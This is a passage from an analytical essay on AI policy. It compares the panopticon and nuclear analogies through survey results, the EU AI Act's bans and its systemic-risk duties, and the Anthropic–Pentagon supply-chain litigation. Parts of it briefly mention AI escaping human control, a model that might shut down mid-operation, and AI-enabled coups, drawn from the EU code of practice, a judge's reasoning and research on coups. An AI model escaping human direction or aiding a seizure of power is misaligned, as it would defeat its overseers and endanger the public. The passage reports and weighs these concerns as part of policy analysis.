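Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, mainly on Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six. None of the themes was surveillance, so the test can't show whether the panopticon comparison would have done better.

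Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and they aim to mobilise the public. That doesn't make their result wrong, and if anything it went against the kind of warning that had persuaded people like them, since they accept that AI could cause human extinction. But they tested only three messages for each theme, and one badly received message about a chatbot therapist lowered the overall score for mental health. The method also ranks messages against one another, so a message that came last might still persuade some people.

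They recommend using worries about jobs and children to build support for laws that would also reduce catastrophic risks. This is nearly the reverse of what Gebru and colleagues feared, because attention to present harms would help address distant ones. The critics could still be dissatisfied, since a campaign that talks about jobs in order to get rules on superintelligence may not fight very hard for workers.

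Trippenbach and colleagues also explain why warnings about nuclear war once worked so well. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, affected public opinion and policy. They point out that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Nobody has comparable memories of an AI disaster. Someone who compares AI to the bomb may be trying to draw on those wartime memories, as Yvette Cooper did when she spoke of an AI Hiroshima, but the message test did not examine whether this works. Its results suggest that "AI could help somebody build a terrible weapon" and "AI could end humanity" are different messages to the public, although writers use the nuclear comparison for both.

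Polls can make preventing extinction and loss of control look much more popular. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely American voters surveyed in June 2026 agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. In the same survey, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answers.

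These figures are compatible with the message test, because agreeing with a statement takes no effort and few people would object to an off switch. The statement about Congress also combined two claims, and people tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads or shows them. When the institute made voters choose between two policies, support for oversight was lower but still strong, at 62% to 78%. The published report contains no question on surveillance, so it can't show which danger voters would put first.

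Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to covering both subjects. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulations for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Respondents first read a balanced account of the benefits and risks in each area. On average they were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation that put safety before innovation, and the preference was about equally strong in all three areas.

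Survey respondents preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies for both policing and warfare, but they wanted international rules more strongly for warfare than for policing. These preferences match the remedies that the two comparisons suggest, which are treaties for weapons and domestic law for police cameras, although the survey did not mention prisons or bombs. Any treaty on military AI would need both the United States and China, but American respondents had no clear preference for international rules and Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

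There seems to be no experiment that directly compares the panopticon and nuclear analogies. A good one would give three groups the same facts about AI, adding the panopticon analogy for one group, the nuclear analogy for another and no analogy for the third. Researchers could then ask everyone to divide a fixed budget between, for example, enforcing privacy law and testing dangerous models. Until someone does this, claims that either analogy misleads the public rest on guesses about how people react.

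### Bans and duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses both kinds of danger. It bans certain uses of AI, including social scoring and some biometric identification (recognising people by their faces or other bodily features). It also imposes duties on the developers of models that pose "systemic risk".

| | Social scoring and live facial recognition by police | Models with systemic risk |
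|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | How somebody uses the system | What the model can do, which the Act presumes from the computing used to train it |
| What the rule requires | Not using AI in this way, with exceptions for the police | Testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping it secure |
| When it entered the law | The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021 | Negotiations in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT |
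| In application since | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| Highest fine for a company | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The ban on social scoring goes back to 2019, when an expert group advising the Commission recommended prohibiting the mass scoring of individuals. Many Europeans had China's "social credit" system in mind, although that consisted mostly of blacklists and local trials and never gave every citizen a single score. The first proposal covered only public authorities, but the final Act covers companies too. It prohibits scoring people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did.

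This is close to Foucault's account of how a judgement about a person's conduct becomes their official class. It is also narrow. A bank may still score borrowers on how they repay their debts, because the score and the lending decision concern the same part of life.

The European Parliament and national governments argued longer over facial recognition. In June 2023 Parliament voted to ban police from using it live in public places, while the governments wanted exceptions. The compromise lets police use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. These limits would prevent police in the EU from routinely scanning shoppers against a broad list of wanted people, as London's force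 does.

The preamble to the Act gives a reason for the ban that Bentham would have recognised, which is that live identification may create "a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from assembling. But the ban covers only live use. Police may still record a crowd and identify people from the footage later, under looser conditions, and the prospect of being identified later gives people much the same reason to stay at home.

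The duties for powerful models came later and had a different origin. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, since few people outside the industry had used one. Many more people did after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A year later, France, Germany and Italy still wanted developers to regulate themselves, partly to protect European start-ups. The final compromise gives every developer of a general-purpose model some duties and adds heavier ones for models with "systemic risk", a term that financial regulators use for dangers to the whole banking system.

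The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Like other computing thresholds, this one will go out of date as training methods improve. The Commission can change the threshold or classify a model below it as risky, but it has to notice the need in time.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice for developers on how to meet these duties. Under the code, they must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The last brings AI that escapes human direction into European regulation, alongside more familiar dangers. Most large American developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

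Someone who had heard only the nuclear comparison would find the Act strange. It bans a scoring system that could never kill anybody, yet permits a model that might help somebody make a virus, as long as the developer tests it and reduces the risk. Legislators have good reasons to treat the two differently. They can define social scoring precisely and see no legitimate use for it, but they cannot define a dangerous model as precisely, and the same model might also help develop a vaccine. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, testing and reporting would be far too weak.

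The Commission's power to fine the developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone most of the rules on "high-risk" systems to December 2027. These systems include software that ranks job applicants, assesses students or helps the police evaluate evidence, as well as facial recognition on recorded footage. The rules on the most dramatic parts of both comparisons therefore already apply, but most of those on the ordinary ranking and examining that Foucault thought so important do not.

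Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the EU's approach is closer to what people in their survey wanted than the American or Chinese approach is. However, the EU's AI Act does not apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The two terms Anthropic refused to drop

In the United States, which has no law like the AI Act, the limits on military AI in early 2026 depended partly on a contract. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare,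 in which a weapon could select and attack people without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a promise to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, American agencies can buy location records from data brokers that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company, and AI could assemble these records into a file on almost anyone. On weapons he argued more narrowly that Claude was not yet reliable enough when a mistake could kill the wrong people.

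The Pentagon objected to giving a supplier a veto. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the best case for the government. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter an essential technology creates a risk for military operations even if it means no harm.

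This is a serious argument, and the panopticon's history supports part of it. In 1811 the Holford committee rejected Bentham's prison mainly because a private contractor would have decided how to treat the prisoners. Citizens can vote out a government but not the head of an AI company, and a company can change its terms whenever it likes. But the committee also wanted independent inspectors, and the "all lawful uses" term would have removed the company's limits without adding a new supervisor.

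Anthropic's limits were also weaker than the dispute made them seem. The company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude, so it would have had to rely on the department's honesty or on someone speaking out. One of the limits protected only Americans and would not have stopped the department from using Claude to watch people elsewhere.

The surveillance clause fits the panopticon comparison well because it is about a state watching its own population. The weapons clause fits the nuclear comparison only in part. Elaine Scarry asks who decides to kill when writing about presidents and missiles, and the same question applies to autonomous weapons. But a drone that chooses its own targets is a very different danger from human extinction. People who find the idea of extinction absurd may still oppose such weapons, and an army could ban them without making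 a superintelligence any safer.

The fear of tyranny connects the two clauses. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei had called for firm limits on both uses to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A government with both could find its opponents without many officials and attack them without soldiers who might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe this danger in their work on coups. Neither the panopticon nor nuclear weapons captures it alone.

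### Two courts and two laws

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He warned that he would otherwise declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, in which it accepted use for all lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance and weapons that referred to existing law.

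Hegseth labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, denied it a fair hearing, and misused a law about sabotage. Lin thought the government's conduct showed that it did not fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat, and after announcing the ban the department kept negotiating and wrote "we are very close here".

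Lin accepted that the department could buy its AI from anyone it liked, but she objected to the much wider penalties. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), lawyers who summarised the case, note that she cancelled the label altogether. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

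On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second label, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an adversary. The appeals court applied a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

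The judges disagreed about what it means for a company to control a model it has already delivered. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote switch, and in California the government no longer disputed this. Katsas answered that Anthropic still shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. He worried that an overly constrained model could shut down in the middle of an operation. The majority also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety.

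Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering deliberate and deceptive interference, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had openly told its customer what the limits were. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat itself.

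Henderson seems to have the better argument about the word, though the majority's worry about dependence on one supplier is reasonable. The department could have dealt with that worry by switching suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. A label designed for threats to national security also frightens a company's other customers. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

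Both sides also used the unpredictability of AI to support their case. Anthropic thought Claude too unreliable to trust with a weapon. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They treated this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude the company. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model of its kind. Switching suppliers wouldn't reduce the risk, so unpredictability is a stronger reason to keep all such models away from weapons than to exclude one company.

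On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, as Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

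The case is about how the government may treat a company that refuses to help it, and neither court had to decide whether the military may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but a later secretary could change that intention without asking Congress or a court.
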